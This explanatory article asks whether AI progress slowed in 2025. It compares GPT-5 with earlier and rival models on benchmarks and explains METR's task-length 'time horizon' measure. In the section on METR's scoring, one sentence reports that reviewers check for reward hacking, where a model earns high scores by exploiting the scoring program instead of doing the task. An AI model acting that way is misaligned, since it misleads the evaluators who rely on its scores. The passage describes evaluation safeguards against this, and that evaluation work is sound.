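# Did AI progress slow in 2025? What the capability measurements showed

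## What was the claim that AI had stalled, and how is AI capability measured?

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of writing to produce text piece by piece. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in late 2022. OpenAI released its GPT-5 model on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Within days, some researchers and journalists concluded that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) had slowed or stopped, while others drew the opposite conclusion from the same model.

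Expectations for GPT-5 were high before its release. The Independent's *OpenAI releases GPT-5* presented the launch as a test of whether AI was still advancing quickly or had plateaued. Reuters, in *OpenAI launches GPT-5 as the AI industry seeks a return on investment* (2025), used a more specific measure, which was whether the improvement over GPT-4 would match OpenAI's earlier improvements. Two early reviewers told Reuters that it did not, although the model's coding and mathematics impressed them.

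*GPT-5 is no slowdown*, the 8 August issue of the newsletter Transformer, collected several remarks that AI had stalled, including "We are seeing the plateau" from François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta. In his 9 August essay *GPT-5*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model "just the latest incremental advance" and argued that the field had hit a wall. On 23 August, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, said in an NSPR interview, *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025), that progress had left its old curve some time after GPT-4 and "got a lot flatter".

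Beth Barnes, who heads METR, which tests what AI systems can do, disagreed at once: "Capability improvement trends are rapid, and GPT-5 is somewhat above-trend." Transformer's writer had first called GPT-5 a "surprisingly incremental release", but decided a day later that this reaction was too hasty. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, in the newsletter Obsolete, argued that progress was continuing "at a fairly steady rate", but acknowledged that GPT-5 might mark a relative slowdown after an exceptionally fast period.

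### The models and how developers improve them

A developer builds a language model in two stages. Pre-training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well how a text will continue. More text and more computation ("compute") generally make the predictions better. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior, for instance so that it follows instructions. Newport compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Reuters attributed GPT-4's leap to more compute and more data. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said that pre-training compute grew about a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but that GPT-5 had no such increase.

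By then developers had found that they could also improve language models by training them, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. The finished model also uses more compute on each question. OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known reasoning model.

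OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI ran its published tests at high reasoning effort, which it describes as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. Many users were not getting the version that earned those scores, which may partly explain why the model landed "with a thud despite strong benchmark scores," as Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) put it.

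A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time of its release. Eight frontier models appear repeatedly in the measurements of 2025.

| Model | Developer | Release | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Answers without extended reasoning |
| o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 | Reasoning model |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | Answers at once or reasons first |
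| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Reasoning model, announced in December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | Answers at once or reasons first |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | Reasoning model |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 2025 | Update of Opus 4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | Fast model and reasoning model behind a router |

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much these models differ in capability, because each company picks its own names. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts how OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February 2025, then postponed GPT-5 again in April and launched o3 instead, which went to the top of the leaderboards. Obsolete argues that OpenAI could have called its December 2024 reasoning model GPT-5, and that the name would have fitted better. The jump to GPT-5 would then have come eight months earlier, even though the models were the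 same.

### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI models. They usually report the percentage of tasks each model got right. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. HumanEval tests whether models can write short computer programs, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether they can repair real software.

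Comparing models from different years is difficult mostly because benchmark scores cannot exceed 100 percent. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that further improvement hardly shows. *New Scientist* had reported that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked the article's writer, Alex Wilkins, which benchmarks he meant, he pointed to MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, GPT-3 had scored 44 percent and GPT-4 86 percent, a gain of 42 points that left only 14 for all later models. On HumanEval, the score had risen from 0 to 67 percent, which left 33 points. No later model could have matched either gain, so GPT-5's smaller gain on these tests is not evidence about the pace of progress.

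A test can also be so hard that every model scores near zero, in which case models can improve a good deal before their scores rise.

Testers respond to saturation by writing harder benchmarks, so older and newer models often lack scores on the same tests. Obsolete looked for GPT-4's results on the eight main benchmarks of a recent composite score and found only one, from a later version of the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead used the tests that were prominent in each period to compare the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It found dramatic improvement in both cases. Epoch AI calls this approach naive, and because the tests differ, the comparison is better at showing that both gains were large than at showing which was larger. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete, which has no upper limit. Other researchers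 use statistical methods to link many overlapping benchmarks into a single index.

Scores also depend on testing conditions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 74.9 percent of a 477-task subset of SWE-bench Verified that the company had checked on its own systems. Obsolete gives 65 percent for the same model on the same benchmark. Comparing one model's score from its developer with another's from an outside tester can therefore produce a ten-point gap between equally capable models, or hide a real one.

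### Four claims under one name

People who said in August 2025 that AI had stalled meant at least four different things, and evidence against one of them may be irrelevant to the others.

One claim was only that GPT-5 was a small step. Testing it means running GPT-5 and a named earlier model on the same unsaturated benchmarks under the same conditions. Even a clear result would not settle whether AI progress in general had stalled. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the model was no big step up from GPT-4 but denies that this implies a stall, because the big jumps of the past came from big increases in pre-training compute and GPT-5 did not have one. This is a sound explanation of why the release might disappoint, but it gives no assurance that the next hundredfold increase in compute will come, or come as quickly as the earlier ones did. If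 such increases became rarer, progress could slow as a result.

A broader claim was that the whole frontier had slowed. Newport called the flattening "an issue across all large language models", and *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) quotes the computer scientist David Bader as saying, "The improvements are slowing down." The right measurement for this claim is a series over several years that records the best result at each date, whichever company built the model. METR's task lengths and the indices that combine many benchmarks both provide one. A single disappointing release leaves the best result unchanged, and a competitor may improve on it the following month.

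Newport also offered a cause. He argued that making models bigger and training them longer "has stopped working across the board", and that companies have turned to post-training, whose gains he considers narrower and more incremental. This is a claim about the return on compute, and testing it would require plotting capability against pre-training compute. Measuring the pace of progress requires plotting capability against time instead. Newport could be right about pre-training even if the most capable models kept improving at the same pace, provided that reasoning models made up the difference.

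Some critics mainly argued that models remained far from human ability. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, an article of 11 August, cites a botched map of North America, the model's inability to learn from its own experience, and its score of 42 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Relevant evidence includes tests that people pass easily and models fail, and comparisons in which professionals judge a model's work beside a colleague's. Marcus's claim of a "wall" is closer to this argument than it first appears. He grants that GPT-5 may be a moderate quantitative improvement, and defines hitting a wall as "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others". His claim is compatible with a rising average score. A later model that stopped making the errors he lists, such as breaking the rules of chess or mishandling the parts of an object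 in an image, would contradict it.

The remaining claim was that the models were not very useful. Newport thought them too unreliable to run software on a company's behalf, and his interviewer cited an MIT report that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The best test of usefulness is an experiment in which people do their real work with and without the tools. A pilot failure rate measured at one point in time cannot show whether the models were improving more slowly than before, and a pilot can fail for reasons within the company. Usefulness can also change independently of capability. Newport expected ordinary users to get better tools soon because companies would put more effort into fitting existing models to particular jobs.

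### Rates, scales and starting dates

A claim that AI progress has slowed is about its rate, which is the change in a measure divided by the time it took. Distance from human ability only describes where models stand at one date. The same is true of the 42 percent score on Humanity's Last Exam, so calculating a rate from it also requires an earlier model's score on the same questions and the time between the two.

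Progress decelerates when its rate falls below the earlier rate on the same measure and scale, continues when the rate stays the same, and accelerates when the rate rises. A model can be bad at a task while models in general are improving at it faster than ever. "Plateau" and "wall" imply that progress has stopped, which is a much stronger claim than deceleration. Evidence could therefore support Bader's "slowing down" and refute Fleuret's "plateau".

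Whether a rate has changed depends on how one expresses it. If a hypothetical measure stands at 10, 20, 40 and 80 in four successive years, it gains more points each year, but its percentage growth stays at 100% a year.

| Year | Value | Gain over the year before | Ratio to the year before | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 1.6 |
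| 4 | 80 | 40 | 2 | 1.9 |

A linear scale shows equal differences as equal distances. The yearly gains are 10, 20 and 40, so the curve bends upwards and growth appears to be accelerating. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. Because each year's value is twice the last, its logarithm rises by the same 0.3 every time, and the points lie on a straight line, so growth appears to be continuing at the same rate. The two pictures diverge more the longer the series runs. Ten doublings multiply a quantity about a thousandfold, as Kucharski notes in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, so a linear chart tall enough for the value after ten doublings squeezes the four values above into the lowest one percent of its height.

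The same new result can show acceleration on one scale and deceleration on the other. Suppose the fifth value is 140. Progress has accelerated on the linear scale, because the gain is 60, up from 40 the year before, but it has slowed on the logarithmic scale, because the ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.75. If the values were percentages on a benchmark, the fifth could not exceed 100, so the doubling would have to end there however capable the models were.

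The starting date matters in the same way. Suppose the measure had stood at 8 and 9 in the two years before the series began. It would then have grown from 8 to 80 over five years, by an average factor of about 1.58 a year. The new factor of 1.75 is an acceleration compared with that five-year average, but a deceleration compared with the factor of 2 over the last three years. Readers therefore can't check a claim that progress sped up or slowed if it specifies neither the scale nor the starting date.

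The same problem arises with real data. METR found that the length of task the models it tested could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every few months in 2024 and 2025, so whether later progress counts as a slowdown can depend on which period it is compared with. The critics of August 2025 also used different starting dates. Bader compared GPT-5 with the first couple of releases, while Newport dated the first signs of trouble to late 2023 or early 2024. Testing Newport's claim requires measurements from before and after that date, not just from the months around GPT-5's release.

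## How large was the step to GPT-5, and compared with which model?

In August 2025, most people compared GPT-5 with the best models they could already use, some of them only weeks old. Comparing it with GPT-4 instead covers 29 months of progress. OpenAI's system card lists GPT-5's fast model as the successor to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from May 2024, and its reasoning model as the successor to o3.

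The size of the step depends heavily on which earlier model GPT-5 is compared with. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI reported 83.3 percent for o3 and 85.7 percent for GPT-5's reasoning model. Epoch AI measured the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 49 percent. On such questions, users could expect a gain of 2.4 points if they had been using o3 and about 37 if they had only used GPT-4o.

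### GPT-5 beside its contemporaries

GPT-5's closest rivals were Claude Opus 4.1 (released two days earlier), Grok 4 (released in July) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (the June version). The table below compares them on SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond and LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

The developers' scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025). Anthropic published its GPQA score in an image, which the programmer Simon Willison transcribed. Epoch AI ran many of the same tests itself and gives the results in its own *Claude Opus 4.1*, on its GPT-5 page and in its check of self-reported GPQA scores. The LMArena scores are from LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* as of 17 October 2025, and GPT-5's position at launch is from Interconnects' *GPT-5 and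 the arc of progress*.

| Model | Release (2025) | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond | LMArena, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 74.9% (OpenAI); 74% (Epoch AI) | 85.7% (OpenAI); 84.5% (Epoch AI) | First at launch (Interconnects); outside the first five entries in October (LMArena) |
| o3 | April | 69.1% (OpenAI) | 83.3% (OpenAI) | Outside the first five entries in October (LMArena) |
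| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 74.5% (Anthropic); 73% (Epoch AI) | 80.9% (Anthropic, from Willison); 77% (Epoch AI) | 1446 in October (LMArena) |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | No score listed (Epoch AI) | 87.5% (xAI, from Epoch AI); 87% (Epoch AI) | Outside the first five entries in October (LMArena) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 June | 58% (Epoch AI) | 86.4% (Google DeepMind, from Epoch AI); 84.8% (Epoch AI) | 1451 in October (LMArena) |

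GPT-5 scored 0.4 points higher than Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, but Anthropic counted all 500 problems and OpenAI counted only its subset of 477, of which GPT-5 solved about 357. On the full set, GPT-5 would have scored between 71.4 percent, if it had failed the other 23 problems, and 76 percent, if it had solved them all. Opus 4.1's score is within that range.

Epoch AI's own runs don't give a consistent order either. The forecaster Peter Wildeford reported in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* (2025) that those runs placed GPT-5 below Opus 4.1 at release. Epoch AI now lists GPT-5 one point above. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it significantly upgraded its scaffold (the software that lets a model read files and run commands during the test) in February 2026. The upgrade may explain the reversal.

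The GPQA scores are more consistent, since Epoch AI found no significant difference between the developers' reported scores and its own. But the models are too close together to rank. Epoch AI puts the standard error, the typical size of chance error in a score, at 2.2 points for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Grok 4. If these errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, which is larger than Grok 4's 2.5-point lead. OpenAI also reported 88.4 percent for GPT-5 pro, a variant that reasons for longer, so which company led depends partly on which version of GPT-5 one counts.

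Interconnects noted that GPT-5 took first place in every LMArena category. Wildeford called its lead over Gemini slight and gave it little weight, because he thought typical voters could no longer tell a good model from a great one. The October leaderboard supports his caution. The first entry led the fifth by only 11 Elo points, a gap at which the higher-rated model wins about 52 votes out of 100. The fifth entry was a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which GPT-5 was supposed to succeed.

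On these three tests, GPT-5 appears to have caught up with its rivals or slightly surpassed them. Other tests in OpenAI's tables show larger gains over o3. On a simulated customer-service test for a telecom company, the score rose from 58.2 to 96.7 percent. The rate of factual errors on FActScore, which checks the claims in a model's written answers, fell from 23.5 to 2.8 percent. But GPT-5 did slightly worse than o3 on the airline version of the customer-service test (62.6 percent against 64.8), and it gained only 1.3 points on MMMU, a test of questions about images. OpenAI chose and ran these tests itself, which is a reason for caution, particularly about the large gains.

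### GPT-5 beside GPT-4

The step to GPT-5 looks much larger when the comparison is with GPT-4, on tests hard enough to allow it. Obsolete cites scores on SWE-bench Verified of 2.8 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4 from late 2023, and 65 percent for GPT-5. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent, and OpenAI reported nearly 97 percent for GPT-5 pro. Better scaffolds may explain some of the SWE-bench gain, but differences in testing are unlikely to explain all of such a large gain.

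Epoch AI compared the GPT generations more systematically, using different tests for each step. It counted gains in percentage points and favoured tests that the earlier version had done poorly on. For the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, these included GPQA Diamond, the hard competition problems in MATH Level 5, and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. It could not use the older tests for both steps because o3 had already scored 93 percent on MMLU, and the smaller model o4-mini had scored 99 percent on HumanEval.

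Epoch AI could not obtain results for the original March 2023 GPT-4 on the three newer tests, so it used a June 2023 version for two of them and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 for the mock AIME. These later versions were probably better, so the true gain to GPT-5 was probably larger than Epoch AI calculated. It also warns that percentage points are an imperfect unit, as going from 90 to 95 percent is arguably harder than going from 50 to 55. Choosing tests that the earlier model does badly on leaves plenty of room for the next one to improve, so this method was likely to find a big gain in both periods if there was any substantial progress at all.

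The analysis also cites METR's task length, which covers all three generations. It grew by a factor of 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by a factor of 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the gap between releases also shrank, from 34 months to 29, so task length doubled at practically the same rate in both periods, about every 6.6 months in the first and every 6.2 months in the second.

### The same scores as odds

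Alex Wilkins told Obsolete that, on the two tests *New Scientist* used, GPT-5 scored only a few points higher than GPT-4 on MMLU and raised the HumanEval score from 67 to 93.4 percent. Saturation explains why these gains had to be smaller than GPT-4's in percentage points, but it doesn't show how large the improvement was.

One way to estimate the size of the step is to convert the scores to odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one. Unlike percentage scores, odds have no upper limit. On HumanEval, GPT-4 scored 67 percent, or about 2 problems solved for each one failed, and GPT-5 scored 93.4 percent, or about 14. The score rose by 26 points and the odds rose about sevenfold.

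The rise in odds from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on HumanEval can't be expressed as a multiple, because GPT-3 solved no problems and its odds were zero. GPT-3 would have had to solve about 23 percent of the problems for the rise to be as small as sevenfold. Converting scores to odds makes the step to GPT-5 look substantial, but the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 still looks bigger.

On MMLU, too, the step from GPT-4 to the models of 2025 remains smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 when scores are converted to odds. GPT-3 scored 44 percent, or odds of 0.79 to 1, and GPT-4 scored 86 percent, or about 6 to 1, which is 7.8 times higher. With o3 representing the models of 2025, the score rose to 93 percent, or about 13 to 1, which is only 2.2 times higher than GPT-4's odds. A model would have needed about 98 percent to match the first step.

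Errors in a test's answer key can distort this calculation. A model that answers every question correctly loses points wherever the key is wrong, so knowledge alone cannot earn a score of 100 percent. The table shows the effect of two hypothetical error rates in MMLU's answer key, assuming that every model loses the point whenever the key is wrong.

| Share of wrong answers in the key | Odds, GPT-3 | Odds, GPT-4 | Odds, o3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to o3 |
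|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.79 | 6.1 | 13 | × 7.8 | × 2.2 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 9.6 | 47 | × 11 | × 4.9 |
| 6.5% | 0.89 | 11.5 | 186 | × 13 | × 16 |

If 5 percent of the answer key is wrong, the second step is less than half as large as the first. If 6.5 percent is wrong, the second step is larger than the first, because o3 would then be within half a point of the highest possible score.

SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to decide whether a repair works, and those tests can be faulty. Epoch AI once estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems were flawed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The auditors found faults in about 59 percent of them, or roughly 82 problems, which is 16 percent of the benchmark. If correct solutions to all of these fail, the highest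 achievable score is about 84 percent, and GPT-5's score in August 2025 was about 9 points below that maximum, rather than 25 points below a maximum of 100.

Differences in testing conditions also matter more near the top of the scale. Epoch AI cites a score of 99 percent for o4-mini on HumanEval. That is odds of 99 to 1, seven times better than those of GPT-5, a later and generally stronger model. o4-mini is unlikely to have been that much better at writing short programs. Odds correct well for the ceiling in the middle of the range, but above 90 percent or so, a few faulty questions or a different prompt can change them more than a generation of progress does.

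### How frequent releases make each step smaller

OpenAI released several models in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* lists GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 among them, and interprets the change from giant leaps to incremental gains as a slowdown in innovation. Interconnects attributes the smaller steps to more frequent releases, and argues that many small steps still add up to a large one.

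If capability improves at a constant rate, the size of a step depends only on the time since the previous release. The odds on HumanEval rose sevenfold in 29 months, which is equivalent to a steady factor of about 1.28 every 3.7 months, the time between the releases of o3 and GPT-5. One such step would take a model from 67 percent to 72 percent, which few users would consider a large gain. From o3 to GPT-5, the odds improved by a factor of 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 1.33 on SWE-bench Verified. A gain of a few points in under four months is therefore about what a user should have expected if nothing had slowed down, although the match doesn't prove that the pace was constant, because these are different tests.

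The GPQA Diamond scores that Epoch AI collected show a large gain spread across several companies' models. Claude 2 scored 35 percent in July 2023, Claude 3 Opus 47 percent in February 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini 60 percent in September 2024, and Grok 4 87 percent in July 2025. Someone who switched directly from Claude 2 to Grok 4 would have seen a jump of 52 points in two years. Grok 4 was already out when GPT-5 was released, so people judged GPT-5 against it. Anthropic's updates were smaller still. Opus 4.1 came out 75 days after Opus 4 and gained 2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 on GPQA Diamond, according to figures Willison transcribed.

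The timing of releases had, by contrast, made the step to GPT-4 look larger. Obsolete points out that ChatGPT launched in late 2022 on technology that was almost a year old, while OpenAI had a far more capable model it had not yet released. When GPT-4 came out a few months later, the public saw more than a few months' progress at once. Competition then pushed companies to release models almost as soon as they had trained them, and no comparable backlog built up before GPT-5.

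Progress can slow even when releases are frequent, and a slowdown would show up as a smaller total gain over a fixed period. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* cannot establish a slowdown from smaller gains per release alone.

### What one release can reveal about a trend

Comparing two models released a few months apart gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate of progress. On GPQA Diamond, the measured gain from o3 to GPT-5 was 2.4 points. If both scores have the standard error that Epoch AI found for GPT-5, and the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 8.5. The scores are therefore consistent both with no progress and with progress three times as fast as measured.

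A company can use better methods to raise a model's scores or to lower its costs, and benchmark tables show only the scores. By Obsolete's figures, processing a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. OpenAI said that GPT-5 outperformed o3 while producing 50 to 80 percent fewer tokens. Wildeford inferred from GPT-5's speed that OpenAI had built it on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. If he was right, OpenAI was not trying to make GPT-5 as capable as it could.

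When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some observers thought that reinforcement learning might produce extremely rapid gains throughout 2025. Wildeford argued that if they were right, GPT-5 should have been a great leap, and that its modest scores were strong evidence against the idea. But GPT-5 was roughly in line with earlier trends, so he did not conclude that progress had slowed, and he kept his forecast for human-level AI at 2033.

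## How does METR measure the length of task an AI can do?

METR compares language models from as far apart as 2019 and 2025 by the length of task they can complete. It collected tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours, timed skilled people on them, and worked out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) calls this length the 50% time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

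### The tasks and their human times

The original suite has 170 tasks from three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
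| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended research problems in machine learning |

METR wrote the SWAA tasks for this study because the oldest models could do almost nothing else. GPT-3 got 65 percent of them right and failed practically everything in the other two sets. The HCAST tasks come from a larger collection of 189 tasks, according to *Think Fast* (2026). One of the shortest is looking up a fact on Wikipedia, which takes a person about a minute. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

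For HCAST, METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the models, with their screens and audio recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make the task lengths about 25 percent longer.

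Kwa and colleagues measured a task's length using only successful human attempts, which made up 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. They left out the failures because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early. But if the people who would have taken longest give up, the task looks shorter than it is. This bias is probably largest for the long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

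Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks from informal test runs and similar tasks, because no timed participant had completed them. People had a fixed eight hours to do as well as they could on each RE-Bench task, so METR counts every one as eight hours long. For SWAA, METR timed its own employees with a purpose-built web app, because its usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement.

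### How METR runs and scores the models

Each model works inside a scaffold until it submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. In the original study, each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. Some tasks give partial credit, so METR set a pass mark for each of them in order to count every attempt as a success or a failure. On HCAST, the mark is the target score that people also had to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

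According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR now runs each task six times. It also has people review suspected cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task.

Many HCAST tasks belong to families of close variants, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. A model that can make one of these puzzles can probably make the others, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. METR therefore weights each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n. Each task in a family of four has a weight of one half, so the family counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

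### From successes and failures to a horizon

METR summarises each model's results with a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time of the task:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

In this formula, t is the human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function ln is the natural logarithm, and exp is its inverse. METR already has t for every task, and it chooses the h and b that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is one half, whatever the slope.

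The formula is simpler when written as odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^b

An AI's odds of completing a task depend only on the ratio of its horizon to the task length, so going from a 10-minute task to a 20-minute one reduces the odds by the same factor as going from a two-hour task to a four-hour one.

This approach is a variant of item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Kwa and colleagues used the time a task takes humans as its difficulty, instead of estimating difficulty from the models' results. A model's ability is therefore measured in minutes, and testing a new model doesn't change the time horizons of the others.

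The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success four times out of five, or odds of 4 to 1. Setting (h / t)^b equal to 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

Two horizons determine the whole curve for GPT-5. METR's first published estimate of the model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform*, a forum user reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes from METR's evaluation. The 50% horizon is 5.48 times the 80% horizon, so b = ln 4 / ln 5.48, or about 0.815.

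| Human time of the task | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 6.1 to 1 | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.36 to 1 | 26% |

A different model could have the same 50% horizon but a very different curve. With a slope of 1.5, it would succeed on 93% of 25-minute tasks but only 13% of eight-hour tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) therefore calls the full curve a more complete summary than the 50% horizon.

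These percentages are predictions from a fitted curve, so the actual success rates can differ. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks affect the estimate of the 80% horizon. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve may flatten, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too flat.

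The GPT-5 figures above come from the original suite, TH1. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks, TH1.1, and estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon on it at 214 minutes.

### The trend since 2019

To measure the pace of progress, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line to the frontier models only. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. By January 2026, METR had TH1 estimates for 33 models, 17 of which it counted as state of the art.

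Kwa and colleagues estimated that the frontier horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, or between 11 and 12 doublings in about six years. The first version of the study gave a doubling time of 212 days, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) cites. A revised version that includes o3 gives 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. METR calculated that interval by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and repeating the analysis each time.

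The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon. If METR happened to choose tasks that were unusually easy for models, every model's horizon would be too long. But if they were all too long by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same.

Errors that affect some task lengths more than others can change the slope of the trend, as Kwa and colleagues found when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. There, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The task lengths on SWE-bench Verified were annotators' estimates, and those for the easiest repairs appear to have been too low. METR's professionals needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four repairs that annotators had estimated at less than 15 minutes each. Underestimating the easy tasks shortens the horizons of weaker, mostly older models, which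 makes later progress look faster.

Growth may have been faster from 2024 even on METR's own tasks. The 143-day doubling time is well below the long-run figure, and o3 was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain. But only seven frontier models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and Kwa and colleagues could not tell whether the difference was noise.

They suggested that the faster growth, if real, might have come from using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out many steps in a row. This could have been a one-time gain, in which case growth would slow once developers had exhausted it. They thought it more likely that such training would make the horizon grow faster than it had from 2019 to 2024.

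### What a horizon does and does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for a task. They measure how difficult the task is, not how long a model can work unattended. METR reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the models complete, partly because they often write code in one go. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

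An AI with a two-hour horizon would fail half of its attempts at tasks that take people two hours, so the horizon doesn't mean that people can hand over their two-hour jobs. Trying again often doesn't help. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Shorter tasks can also be unsuitable for automation. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. METR can't measure horizons at 99 percent reliability because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones among them.

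The 80% horizon is a better guide for someone who needs fairly dependable work, although one failure in five is still a lot. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at about the same pace. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* estimates that once models can complete a task half the time, they will take another 14 months, or two doublings, to complete it 80% of the time. The gap between GPT-5's two horizons is about two and a half doublings, or 17 months at the long-run pace.

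The human times also come from people who were new to the particular job. Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make a few real repairs and improvements to METR's own software. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a newcomer 81. The models' success rates were consistent with the newcomers' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

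METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Dividing every horizon by 5 or 18 would go too far, because those figures come from only a few jobs and METR designed its main tasks to need little background knowledge.

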